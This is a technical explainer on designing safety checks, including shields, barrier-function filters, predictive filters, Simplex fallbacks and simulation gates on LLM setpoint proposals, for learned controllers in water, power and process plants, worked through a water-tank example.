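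If a program writes several values in one OPC UA request, the server may process them in any order, and some may succeed while others fail. The sender is responsible for undoing the successful ones. A request that starts a pump and sets its flow might therefore start the pump at the old setpoint. The sender can avoid this by sending the setpoint in its own request and starting the pump only after the setpoint is confirmed.

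### What the protocols guarantee

A command may pass through more than one protocol. For example, a learned controller might write to an OPC UA server, which then uses Modbus to reach the PLC. Each protocol protects only its own part of the path. Utilities also commonly use DNP3, which connects control centres with remote sites, and IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations.

| Protocol | Who sent the command? | Has anyone altered it? | Is it on time? |
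|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP | No proof; a device may filter by network address | Catches accidental damage but not tampering | No timestamp or expiry time |
| Modbus/TCP Security | Certificates identify both sides | Detects tampering and replayed messages | No timestamp or expiry time |
| OPC UA | Certificates and user log-ins, if the plant enables security | Signatures detect tampering, if enabled | Timestamps, but no guaranteed delivery time |
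| DNP3 | No proof without an optional security extension | Checksums catch accidental damage; the extension detects tampering | Can timestamp data, but no guaranteed delivery time |
| IEC 61850 | Commands name their originator; proof requires a companion standard, IEC 62351 | Protection against tampering also requires IEC 62351 | Sets target times, down to a few milliseconds for the fastest messages, which the network's designers must meet |

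Plain Modbus/TCP, the version for ordinary computer networks, has the weakest protection. *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (Modbus-IDA, 2006), which the Modbus Organization still offers to developers on its *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page, defines a message header that holds only a transaction number, a protocol number, a length and the address of the receiving unit. The transaction number matches replies to requests and does not show whether a command is new. Access control is optional, so a device without it accepts commands from any computer that can connect.

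The secure version wraps the same message in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects websites. Under the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), each side presents a certificate, and the sender's certificate can include a role such as "Operator". The device can check that role on every request and refuse any request the role does not permit. A plant could give the learned controller a role that lets it write only to the inflow register. However, the specification leaves the rules for each role to the product, so not every device will support one that specific. TLS also does not catch a wrong scale factor, so an authorised program could still send 900 instead of 250.

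Older links may not even have this option. Modbus over serial cables, which can run for more than a kilometre, still lacks standardised security, according to *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*, a draft by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) for an internet standards working group. The problem grows as more equipment comes under remote control. SunSpec, an industry alliance for solar and battery equipment, notes that designers of traditional Modbus/TCP systems did not expect control signals to cross semi-public networks.

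For urgent messages, IEC 61850 lets a protective device broadcast its state to other devices without waiting for replies. The device repeats these broadcasts, called GOOSE messages, and each copy includes a counter and the time for which it remains valid. If that time runs out before another copy arrives, the receivers detect that they have lost contact. This method suits signals that must open a breaker within milliseconds, but a new setpoint for the tank every five minutes does not need such speed.

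### Select before operate

DNP3 and IEC 61850 offer a procedure called select-before-operate for commands where a mistake would be costly, such as opening a breaker. In DNP3 it works as follows:

1. The control centre sends a "select" request that names the output and the desired value.
2. The remote device checks that it can carry out the request, returns a copy and starts a timer. Nothing moves yet.
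3. The control centre compares the copy with what it sent.
4. If they match, it sends an "operate" request. The device acts only if this request matches the selection, has the next sequence number and arrives before the timer runs out.

IEC 61850 has a similar procedure, in which the device refuses selections from other senders while one sender has a piece of equipment selected. In a variant with "enhanced security", the device also reports whether the equipment reached the commanded state. Despite its name, this variant does not protect against attackers.

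Select-before-operate catches a command that changes in transit or reaches the wrong output, but not one that was already wrong when sent. With the faulty scale factor, the tank's software would select 900, receive 900 back and go ahead. The procedure would catch this error only if the PLC sent back the flow it derived from the command, 0.9 m³/s, and the software compared that with the 0.25 m³/s the learned controller had chosen.

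### What a safe command carries

The value alone does not let the PLC judge whether a command is genuine, current and meant for the present situation. Five more fields provide that information. In the tank, a command based on a level reading at 10:00:00 might carry these:

| Field | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender identity | The learned controller's certificate | An unauthorised program moves the pump |
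| Sequence number | 1412, following 1411 | An old or repeated message replaces a newer one |
| Time of the data used | 10:00:00 | A command based on an outdated level takes effect |
| Expiry time | 10:05:30 | A command stays in force after its successor should have arrived |
| Mode | Normal filling | A command for one operating state acts in another, such as cleaning |

Checking only the expiry time can let through a command based on old data. Suppose a network fault delays the command until 10:04:50. The command has not expired, but the level it was based on is almost five minutes old, and any check at the sender used that same old level. The PLC rejects this command if it refuses any whose data are more than 30 seconds old, a period in which the level can rise by at most 18 cm.

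The data time should be the time of the oldest important measurement, not the time the command is sent. Luo and colleagues' system filled short gaps in a sensor's data with earlier readings, so a new command could use some old data. The clocks must also agree. If the PLC's clock is one minute slow, data that are 80 seconds old appear only 20 seconds old and pass the test.

The mode matters because the same command can have different effects at different times. Some of the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues describe can run their chillers with compressors or, in cold weather, without them. Their program always sent settings for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply. This works when each setting belongs to only one mode. In the tank, a single inflow register serves both filling and cleaning, so the PLC also needs the mode that the command was meant for.

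Modbus has no place for most of these fields, but engineers can put the sequence number, times and mode in neighbouring registers and write them together with the setpoint in one request. The PLC's program must check them before it uses the setpoint. Verifying the sender still requires TLS or similar protection, because anyone who can write the setpoint can also write the other registers. The time fields are necessary even with TLS, because it blocks replayed messages but accepts a five-minute-old decision that the learned controller's own software sends late.

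### When the commands stop

A learned controller's commands can stop because its program crashes, its server loses power or the network fails. To detect this, the PLC usually monitors a counter in its memory, called a heartbeat, that the sender regularly increases. A timer in the PLC, called a watchdog, restarts whenever the counter changes. If the timer runs out, the PLC treats the sender as failed.

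In the tank example, the PLC cannot wait for the next decision, because at full inflow the tank could overflow first. Instead, the sender could increase the counter every 10 seconds, with the watchdog set to 30 seconds. The counter should advance only while the decision program is working. If a separate communication program advances it, the heartbeat can continue for hours after the learned controller has frozen. The expiry time gives some extra protection, because a frozen controller issues no new commands and its last one expires.

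Each downstream device needs similar protection against a failure of the device before it. If the PLC stops but its output stays at 13.6 mA, the pump's drive still receives a normal signal and keeps the pump running.

Once the watchdog runs out, the PLC can respond in three ways.

**Holding the last value** avoids disturbing the plant during a brief interruption, but it becomes dangerous if the last command was only suitable for a short time or if conditions change. With inflow held at 0.25 m³/s, the water rises from 4.0 m to the 5.0 m limit in about 17 minutes. At full inflow, it takes less than three minutes.

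**Handing over to the fallback controller** keeps the plant running. The tank's PLC, for example, could hold the water at 4.0 m with a simple PID loop. But the fallback may depend on the same sensor or network that has just failed, or it may take over in conditions it wasn't designed for. Engineers may also neglect a controller that seldom runs. In the Trane buildings, the rule-based controller took over when no safe action remained, when the learned controller broke a constraint by too much, or when a software bug kept the learned controller from producing an action.

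A **trip** stops the pump, which rules out an overflow, but the water then falls by 4 mm a second, and a tank at 4.0 m is empty in about 17 minutes. At a waterworks, that could leave homes or firefighters without water. A cooling plant that trips lets its building or computers overheat, and a power station that trips during a shortage makes the shortage worse. If many sites rely on one remote service and all trip when it fails, a software fault causes a regional outage.

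For the tank, a combination works best. The PLC holds the last setpoint until the watchdog times out at 30 seconds, then switches to the fallback. The water can rise by no more than 18 cm in those 30 seconds. The independent trip at 5.3 m remains ready throughout both stages. A plant that is safe to stop but unsafe to keep running, such as one heating a reactive chemical, may need to trip sooner.

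Returning to learned control also needs a rule. At the German factory, the learned controller resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range. This keeps interruptions short, but a plant near a limit could switch back and forth repeatedly. In the Trane buildings, after someone had manually disabled the program, it could not resume until Trane flipped a switch. Requiring a waiting time or a narrower temperature range before learned control resumes would reduce the switching without needing a person each time.

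### Changing controllers without a jolt

When one controller takes over from another, the setpoint or pump speed may jump. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the new controller starts from the current value and changes it gradually.

The main difficulty is the PID controller's memory of past errors, its integral term. Suppose the fallback aims for a level of 4.0 m and calculates its inflow as

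q = 0.1 × (4.0 − h) + I

where h is the level and I is the integral term. (It does not use the third PID term, the prediction.) While the learned controller runs the plant, the fallback has no effect on the level, but if it keeps calculating, it goes on adding up errors. After a long period below 4.0 m, I may have climbed to its maximum of 0.5. If the fallback takes over when the water is at 4.4 m and the inflow is 0.25 m³/s, its first command is −0.04 + 0.5 = 0.46 m³/s. The inflow almost doubles even though the water is already too high.

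To prevent this, the PLC sets I at the moment of transfer so that the formula gives the current inflow. Here I = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the first command is 0.25 m³/s. The fallback then reduces the inflow step by step. Likewise, when the learned controller regains control, it should apply its rate limit to the current setpoint, not to the last command it sent before losing control.

Bumpless transfer is wrong for some emergencies. If the PLC removes the learned controller for commanding full inflow at 4.8 m, a smooth transfer starts at full inflow, and the water reaches the operating limit in 33 seconds. The PLC should instead cut the flow at once, despite the jolt.

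### When two sources write the same setpoint

If two programs write to the same register, the later value replaces the earlier one. Suppose an operator sets the tank's inflow to 0.1 m³/s at 10:01 because of work on a pipe downstream, and the learned controller writes 0.25 m³/s at 10:05. No alarm reports the change, and a Modbus register doesn't record who wrote the new value. If a schedule or an energy-saving program also writes to the register, the pump may keep speeding up and slowing down as the sources overwrite each other's values. OPC UA doesn't settle such conflicts either. The OPC Foundation leaves the order of writes undefined even when a single request contains two values for the same variable.

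In the safer design, the learned controller, the operator and the fallback each write only to their own register, and the PLC copies one of the three values into the active setpoint according to a mode switch. In the Trane buildings, the learned program could send recommendations at any time, but the building system used them only after an operator switched to AI control.

Building systems often use BACnet, a protocol that ranks commands by priority instead. Each command goes into one of 16 priority slots, and the occupied slot with the highest priority determines the value. An operator's manual setting can thus override a learned controller without erasing its command. But the manual setting stays in force until someone releases it, so if the operator forgets, the learned controller can send commands for weeks with no effect on the equipment.

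With either design, the learned controller should read back the active setpoint and its source. Otherwise it may attribute the operator's changes to its own commands, and a controller that is still learning will then learn the wrong effects for those commands.

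## How does a safety check decide whether a command may pass?

A safety check needs a rule for telling safe commands from unsafe ones and a response to the unsafe ones. A gate blocks an unsafe command, while a safety filter replaces it with a nearby safe one. The simplest rules use only the command itself. Others also use measurements of the plant and a model of how it will respond. These rules can permit more commands, but they fail when the measurements or the model are wrong.

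### Bounds and rate limits

A fixed bound compares the command with a constant. In the tank, the upper bound of 0.5 m³/s keeps out impossible values, such as the 0.9 m³/s that came from the wrong scale factor. It does not prevent an overflow, because the danger depends on the water level. Full inflow is harmless at 2 m, where it raises the level to 3.8 m by the next decision, but at 4.8 m it raises the water past the operating limit in 33 seconds. A bound that was safe at every level would have to be 0.2 m³/s, the rate of outflow, and the tank could then never fill.

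Power grids have the same problem. Su and colleagues note that the commands themselves, such as a generator's output, are easy to limit. The main difficulty is keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within range, because the grid responds nonlinearly.

Bounds on single commands also miss harmful combinations, such as a pump running against a closed valve. In simulations of building heating, *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) added a guard against combinations of actuator settings that were physically unreasonable even though each setting was within simple bounds.

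A rate limit catches sudden jumps but not a steady error. An inflow that stays at 0.25 m³/s never violates a rate limit, yet it adds 30 cm of water every five minutes.

A rate limit can block a correction the plant needs. Suppose the tank's limit of 0.05 m³/s per decision applies in both directions and the pump is running at full flow. The learned controller then needs six decisions to reduce the inflow to 0.2 m³/s, and the water rises by 4.5 m in the meantime. Unless fast reductions would damage the equipment, the limit should apply only to increases.

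### Checking where the command leads

A better rule for the tank uses the water level. For a level L and a requested inflow q, the tank's formula predicts L + 6(q − 0.2) at the next decision. Requiring this to stay at or below 5.0 m gives

q ≤ 0.2 + (5 − L)/6

The largest safe inflow is therefore 0.367 m³/s at 4.0 m and 0.233 m³/s at 4.8 m. The rule works only if the level reading is correct and the outflow stays at 0.2 m³/s for the whole five minutes. If consumers stopped drawing water just after the check approved 0.367 m³/s at 4.0 m, the inflow would be enough to raise the level to 6.2 m, well above the rim.

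A safety check sometimes has to look more than one decision ahead. A car approaching a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, and a check that reacts only at the last step would act too late to stop it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts a command as safe only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and offers at least one further safe command. A plant that starts in such a state can stay within its limits throughout the period the definition covers.

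A check of this kind may reject commands that were in fact safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. To guarantee this, it needs what Krasowski and colleagues call a conformant model, whose predictions include everything the real plant might do, allowing for disturbances and errors in the model itself. Su and colleagues warn that constraints satisfied in theory may be violated in a real power system, because simulations differ from the grid and because renewable output and demand are uncertain.

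### Before the choice or after it

A check can remove the unsafe commands before the learned controller chooses, or correct the choice afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents both versions and calls the check a shield. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve admits 1 to 2 litres a second, and consumers draw 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

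They build the shield in four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds".
2. They describe the tank with a simplified model that includes every way the real level could change.
3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game. One player picks the valve position, and the other picks the most harmful inflow and outflow that the model allows. The algorithm finds every state from which the first player can always avoid a violation.
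4. The shield permits only those valve positions that are certain to keep the tank in one of these states.

For this small tank, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. This limit is derived from the requirements and the model, not chosen by an engineer. The shield interferes as little as possible, since it forbids a valve position only if that position could lead to a violation under the model. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, which restricts the method to small problems.

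The ways of applying a check fall into three groups. Masking happens before the controller chooses a command, while replacement and projection happen afterward. Suppose the controller would otherwise choose full inflow at 4.8 m, and the rule is the five-minute one derived above.

| Method | Result at 4.8 m | What the check must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The controller can choose only between 0 and 0.233 m³/s | All the safe commands, or a large enough set of them |
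| Replacement | A safe command from elsewhere, such as the fallback's 0.12 m³/s, takes effect | Whether the request is safe, and one safe alternative |
| Projection | 0.233 m³/s takes effect | The safe command closest to the request |

When the controller chooses from a list, masking sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

π′(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s,b) π(b|s)

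Here π(a|s) is the controller's original probability of choosing action a in state s, φ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum runs over all actions b. If no action is safe, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default policy in this case. It also warns that an inaccurate shield can discard the best action even when it is safe.

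Engineers can add replacement or projection to a controller that has already been trained, because neither method needs access to its internals. Replacement is the least demanding method to implement, since the check needs only one trusted alternative. Projection stays closer to the controller's original command, but it requires a measure of distance between commands, which may not exist for choices such as which of three chillers to start.

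Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. That is mildly encouraging for plants, which usually have a fallback controller already, but tests on a drone are weak evidence of how a method would perform in a waterworks. Of the 47 studies in their survey, only six concerned power systems, and most of the others dealt with drones, cars, robots or standard test problems.

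How much a safety check reduces performance also depends on whether the controller trained with it. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), controllers that train with such a check, called a shield, learn a nearly optimal strategy within its restrictions. If the shield is added only after training, the controller may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it, so the corrections reduce performance more.

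A controller trained with a corrective shield still needs the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score an unsafe choice that the shield has corrected. If the controller receives a penalty, it tends to avoid such choices, but its final policy is not guaranteed to exclude them all. If it receives the reward earned by the corrected action, it has no reason to avoid them.

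### The barrier condition

A control barrier function turns a limit on the plant's state into a limit on the command. Engineers define a function b that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. They then require that b never shrink faster than a set fraction of its current value:

db/dt ≥ −γb

The constant γ determines how fast the plant may approach its limit. Since b can at worst decay exponentially towards zero, it never becomes negative. The general form allows other increasing functions of b in place of γb.

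For the tank, b = 5 − L, the distance to the operating limit. The level rises at (q − outflow)/A, where A is the cross-section, so b changes at −(q − outflow)/A. Putting this into the condition gives

−(q − outflow)/A ≥ −γ(5 − L)

q ≤ outflow + Aγ(5 − L)

With A = 50 m², an outflow of 0.2 m³/s and γ = 0.01 per second, the maximum permitted inflow is 0.2 + 0.5(5 − L) m³/s. At 4.0 m this is 0.7 m³/s, more than the pump can deliver, so a request for 0.5 m³/s passes unchanged. At 4.8 m the filter cuts the same request to 0.3 m³/s. Full inflow remains available up to 4.4 m, and above that the permitted inflow falls steadily to 0.2 m³/s at 5 m.

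These figures hold only if the filter recalculates the limit continuously, or at least many times a minute. If the PLC held 0.3 m³/s for five minutes from 4.8 m, the water would rise by 0.6 m to 5.4 m, except that the independent trip would stop the pump at 5.3 m. For a held command, engineers need a discrete version of the condition. Wang uses one that requires the margin at the next step to be at least (1 − α) times the present margin. With α = 1 and a five-minute step, it becomes the rule from the previous example.

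| Water level | Barrier limit, recalculated continuously | Limit for a command held for five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 0.5 m³/s (pump maximum) | 0.367 m³/s |
| 4.4 m | 0.5 m³/s | 0.3 m³/s |
| 4.8 m | 0.3 m³/s | 0.233 m³/s |
| 5.0 m | 0.2 m³/s | 0.2 m³/s |

The right γ depends on the equipment. With γ = 1 per second, the filter would allow full inflow until the water was 6 mm below the limit, which is too late for a pump that can raise the level by 6 cm while it stops. With a smaller γ, the filter starts reducing inflow earlier, and the tank fills more slowly.

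When there are several commands at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the commands closest to the requested ones that satisfy the barrier condition. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the solution when there is one barrier condition and no other limit on the commands, so the filter can run on modest hardware.

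Finding a suitable b is harder. For the tank, b can be the distance to the limit, because the pump can always slow down in time. In a reactor that keeps heating up after its heater switches off, b would have to account for the heat still to come as well as the distance to the temperature limit.

The term "barrier function" is used for two different methods. Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that only encourage safe behaviour, by which they mean terms that shape the controller's training. A barrier filter corrects each command as the plant runs, and it can guarantee that the plant stays within the limit if its model of the plant is accurate.

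That condition matters even in the tank. If consumers stop drawing water but the filter still calculates with an outflow of 0.2 m³/s, it will continue to allow an inflow of 0.2 m³/s when the water is at 5.0 m. The water will then keep rising and reach the trip level about 140 seconds later.

### Planning a way back

A predictive safety filter checks a command by looking for a complete plan that begins with it. At each decision it searches for a sequence of commands that meets three requirements:

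- The first command is as close as possible to the requested one.
- Every predicted state along the way stays within the limits.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, a group of states in which a known, simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The plant carries out only the first command in the plan, and the filter makes a new plan at the next decision. If the filter cannot find one, the plant follows the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in the terminal set. Krasowski and colleagues credit Wabersich and Zeilinger with this formulation, and Schürmann and colleagues with using the old plan as a backup.

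Planning ahead is useful when the plant cannot reverse a command quickly. Suppose changing the inflow by more than 0.05 m³/s per decision, in either direction, damages the tank's pipework. The water is at 4.0 m, the inflow is 0.3 m³/s, and the learned controller requests 0.35 m³/s. The five-minute rule lets this pass because the water will reach only 4.9 m. But the lowest inflow available at the next decision is 0.3 m³/s, which takes the water to 5.5 m, the height of the rim.

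A predictive filter would reject 0.35 m³/s because no safe plan starts with it. It would cut the request to about 0.305 and plan to follow with 0.255, 0.205 and then 0.2. Under this plan the water levels off just below 5.0 m.

The filter needs a model that stays accurate over the whole plan and a computer that can solve the problem before the command is due. An ordinary predictive filter also assumes that nothing unexpected disturbs the plant. Some versions tolerate bounded disturbances or measurement errors, but they must leave a margin for the worst case, so they reject more commands. Engineers can keep that margin small by estimating the size of the disturbances from operating data, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a disturbance larger than any in the data.

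### Switching to the fallback controller

A plant can take control away from the learned controller whenever the situation becomes risky, instead of correcting single commands. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, cites 1998 and 2001 papers by Lui Sha and others for the idea, and describes this family of designs as a trusted simple mechanism around an untrusted complex controller.

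The switch must happen while the fallback can still recover. In the tank, the PLC could switch to the fallback at 4.9 m. Even if the pump ran at full flow for another 10 seconds, the water would reach only 4.96 m. The fallback, with its integral term reset to 0.2, would then command 0.11 m³/s and bring the level down.

A later variant, model predictive shielding, makes the same decision by prediction. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot certify that the plant could recover from the learned action.

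Simplex is easier to verify because engineers don't need to prove anything about the learned controller. They need to prove only that the fallback works from every state in which the switch could occur, and that the switch occurs in time. However, the plant loses all the benefit of learned control during each takeover, even if a small correction to one command would have been enough.

The threshold also applies only to the quantity being measured, so the check can miss a failure like the low supply temperature at the German research factory.

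### Simulating the command first

A gate can also test the command on a simulated copy of the plant. Rosenthal built such a gate for a standard simulation of a 40-stage distillation column. The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and includes no trial on real equipment.

Every five minutes a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the state of the column and proposes setpoints for the composition of the top and bottom products. Simple rules reject impossible proposals, such as a top target below the bottom one. The gate then tests what remains, and a conventional predictive controller adjusts the flows to reach the accepted targets. The gate works as follows:

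1. It copies the current state of the column.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets, with the incoming feed held at its present value.
3. It tests the result against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the amount of liquid at each end of the column, the physical feasibility of the compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators.
4. If the result violates any constraint, or if the simulation fails, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

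The gate greatly reduced the worst errors. At one operating point, Rosenthal raised the feed flow by 20 percent and ran the column ten times with the gate and ten times without. The error was the deviation of the two products from their specification, summed over an hour. Its 95th percentile, which with ten runs is close to the worst run, fell from 11.46 without the gate to 0.77 with it. The median fell from 6.40 to 0.49. At a second operating point, the 95th percentile fell from 9.48 to 0.60.

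The large errors arose when the language model treated the disturbed state of the column as a new specification and changed its targets to match, which happened in six of the ten runs without the gate.

The gate did not detect the start of this drift because each early target was only slightly wrong and kept the column within all nine constraints for the simulated 30 minutes. The danger came from the later targets, which the gate did not simulate. It intervened once a proposal led to a violation within the simulated period, but by then the last accepted target had drifted too. The gate therefore limited how far the column moved from its specification but did not bring it back. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery returned to specification within the hour.

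Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt worked better than the gate. The instruction removed the ambiguity about the specification, and the drift did not occur in any of ten new runs. The median error in those runs was 0.13 without a gate, compared with 0.49 with the original prompt and the gate.

In a larger test, the gate examined 1,839 proposals over 200 runs and blocked 590 of them.

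| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful target with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target to use | 51 |

Of these 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the gate's upper limit on top-product purity was the same as the specification, 0.99, and they had little to do with the language model. After many disturbances the conventional controller settled above that value by 0.00004 to 0.0006, and the gate counted this as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first decision in all 50 runs, although the language model behaved well there.

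Only 56 blocks had a cause other than the specification lying on the limit, so at least 262 of the 318 useful blocks occurred for that reason. In those cases the gate was blocking almost everything, without detecting that the proposal was poor, and the specification it substituted happened to be the better target.

Rosenthal suggests setting operating targets far enough inside the limits to leave room for normal variation, but the study does not test this. In the tank, the target would be 4.9 m rather than 5.0 m.

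Rosenthal also used the logged safety margins to recalculate whether the gate should have blocked each of the 1,839 proposals, and every result matched the gate's decision. As Rosenthal acknowledges, this shows only that the log is consistent, because the margins came from the gate's own simulation. An independent test would compare the predictions with what a real column did.

The study's main weakness as evidence for the method is that it did not use a real column. The gate's simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so only future changes in the feed could make its predictions wrong. A gate on real equipment would also have to cope with errors in its model of the plant.

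The trials offer some guidance on when a gated language model would be worth having. Starting from a poor state, the ungated model reached its targets with about a third of the error of the predictive controller alone. When it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times the controller's. A second language model was also worse than the controller at this task, by a factor of about two.

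### When no safe command exists

Sometimes every available command breaks a limit. Suppose a water main bursts and the outflow from the tank rises to 0.6 m³/s, so that the level falls even at full inflow. A check that enforces a minimum level will eventually reject every command, including full inflow, which is the best one available. If it stops the pump whenever it rejects a command, it makes the shortage worse.

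Several of the methods are designed to ensure that the check never rejects every action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action, and the definition Krasowski and colleagues use has the same purpose. These guarantees hold only while the plant behaves as the model assumes, and it probably would not after a main burst. The limits can also conflict with each other, as they did in the Trane buildings.

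One answer is to let the filter break a limit when it cannot avoid doing so. Wang's barrier filter does this by adding a large penalty for any violation, so it chooses the command with the smallest violation. In the burst-main example, such a filter would choose full inflow. But the limit is then no longer absolute, and someone must decide which limits may be broken and in what order.

Zhong and colleagues set out a fixed sequence of responses for robots. The robot first stops. If that fails, it backs up to the last position where it had a safe option, then searches again with more candidate actions, and finally calls a human operator. The sequence relies on a stopping manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. Waterworks and power stations often have no such manoeuvre because stopping itself causes harm. Their engineers must therefore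 work out a specific response for each operating state.

Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the system uses each response, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is of little use.

### Filters that create new resting points

A safety filter can prevent a plant from reaching its target even when the target is safe. Suppose the tank's engineers set the outflow in the barrier formula to zero to protect against a sudden loss of demand. The maximum permitted inflow becomes 0.5(5 − L). At 4.6 m this equals the actual outflow of 0.2 m³/s, so the water stops rising. A learned controller with a target of 4.8 m will request more water at every decision, but the filter will keep the level at 4.6 m, a limit the engineers did not choose.

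In plants with several variables, such points are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues explain that a barrier filter can create them even when the original controller would bring the plant to its target from any starting state. Some of the new resting points are stable, so the plant returns to them after a small disturbance. The filtered plant may also cycle endlessly, or some of its variables may grow without bound, even though the plant never enters the forbidden region. A safety proof for the filter therefore does not show that the plant will still reach its target.

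A gate can make the tank level cycle. Suppose the learned controller always requests full inflow, and the gate stops the pump for five minutes whenever the five-minute rule rejects the request. Starting from 4.0 m, the level at successive decisions is 2.8, 4.6, 3.4, 2.2 and 4.0 m, after which the pattern repeats every 25 minutes. A filter that cut the request to the largest safe inflow would fill the tank to 5.0 m and hold it there.

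*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links oscillation to the principle of minimum interference, under which a shield intervenes only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action. Intervention then always happens at the edge of the safe region, where the plant may swing back and forth.

Engineers can reduce these effects by designing the controller and the filter together. Chen and colleagues use one optimisation to adjust the controller along with the counterpart of γ and the weights that define the "closest" command. In simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, this removed some of the unwanted stable resting points while the system stayed within its safe region. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not apply directly to a neural network.

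### Filters that hide a bad controller

A filter that works well can make an incompetent controller look competent. The tank controller that always requests full inflow has learned nothing about water levels, and without a filter it would let the water rise past the operating limit. With the continuous barrier filter, the level rises quickly to 4.4 m, then more slowly, and settles just below 5.0 m, so the level records would show a well-run tank.

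Wang proposes measuring the controller and its protection separately. The method predicts how far each of the controller's original commands would have taken the plant outside its limits, and makes the same prediction for the command the plant carried out. It also records how much each protective layer changed the command. Wang applied the method to simulated heating systems in which a barrier filter, then a guard, could correct each command. The guard kept commands close to those in past operating data.

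| Controller | Average predicted violation before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 |
| Neural network that imitates past commands | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Neural network trained to need less correction | 0.028 | 0.159 |

The rule-based controller depended most on the barrier filter, so a filter can hide faults in rule-based controllers as well as learned ones. For the network that imitated past commands, 85 percent of the correction came from the guard, so anyone who looked only at the total correction would have misjudged the barrier filter's contribution.

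For both networks in the table, however, the predicted violations of the temperature limits were larger after the corrections than before. This is probably because the guard enforced equipment settings that were familiar and consistent, but not always the most comfortable. When a plant has several protective layers, one layer can partly undo the effect of another.

Wang then repeated the simulations with the guard switched off. The network trained to need less correction chose extreme combinations of settings, which used 2.6 million kWh, compared with 586 kWh when the guard was on. It had learned to minimise an estimate of energy use that was wrong for settings absent from the training data, a fault that was almost invisible with the guard on.

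Tests with the protection off belong in a simulator, because on a real plant they would cause the accidents that the check exists to prevent. On the real plant, engineers can compare each command the controller requests with the one the check lets through. If the tank's filter used to cut one request in a hundred and starts to cut one in five, either the controller or the conditions have changed, even if the water has never risen above 5.0 m.

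## Where in the command path should the safety check sit?

A check that enforces a hard limit, such as the tank's 5.0 m, belongs close to the actuator, where its data are fresh and little can change the command afterwards. Earlier checks are still worth having because they can use forecasts and plant-wide data that a local controller lacks. The case for this arrangement comes from computer security principles and timing calculations. Field trials don't settle the question because Google, Trane, Yokogawa and the German research factory each ran one arrangement, and none reports moving the same check elsewhere to compare results.

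### The four positions compared

| Test | Inside the learned controller | At the sender | In the PLC | Independent safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every command pass through it? | Only the controller's own | Only commands sent through the same software | All network commands, but not a manual switch at the pump | It measures the water, so it acts whatever the source of the command |
| How old are its data? | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Usually under a second | Usually under a second |
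| What can alter the command afterwards? | Every later step | Unit conversion, the network, other programs that write to the register | The PLC's output and the pump's drive | Nothing in the control system, though its own breaker can fail |
| What can it take into account? | Forecasts, the whole plant, the controller's own uncertainty | Forecasts, the whole plant, simulations | A few local sensors and whatever fits into one scan | One or a few measurements and fixed thresholds |
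| Can engineers verify it? | With great difficulty | Partly, but the software is large and changes often | Yes, if the program is short | Yes, most easily |

A check inside the learned controller has more information than a check elsewhere in the command path, but it is also the least independent. If the controller's model of the tank is wrong, the same error can produce a bad command and let it pass the check. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey programs that predict the effects of their own actions. They warn that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that parts of such a system that share data and internal representations can fail together. Retraining the controller may also change the check, so engineers would have to retest the check after every update.

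Separate software at the sender avoids some of this, but it checks only the commands that pass through it. In the tank example, the operator's screen, an energy-saving program and a maintenance laptop may all be able to write to the same PLC. A check in the PLC covers all three, but not someone turning a manual switch on the pump's panel. The independent trip still works in that case because it cuts the pump's power supply. However, it measures only the water level, and it acts only when the water is already 30 cm above the operating limit.

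### The argument for checking last

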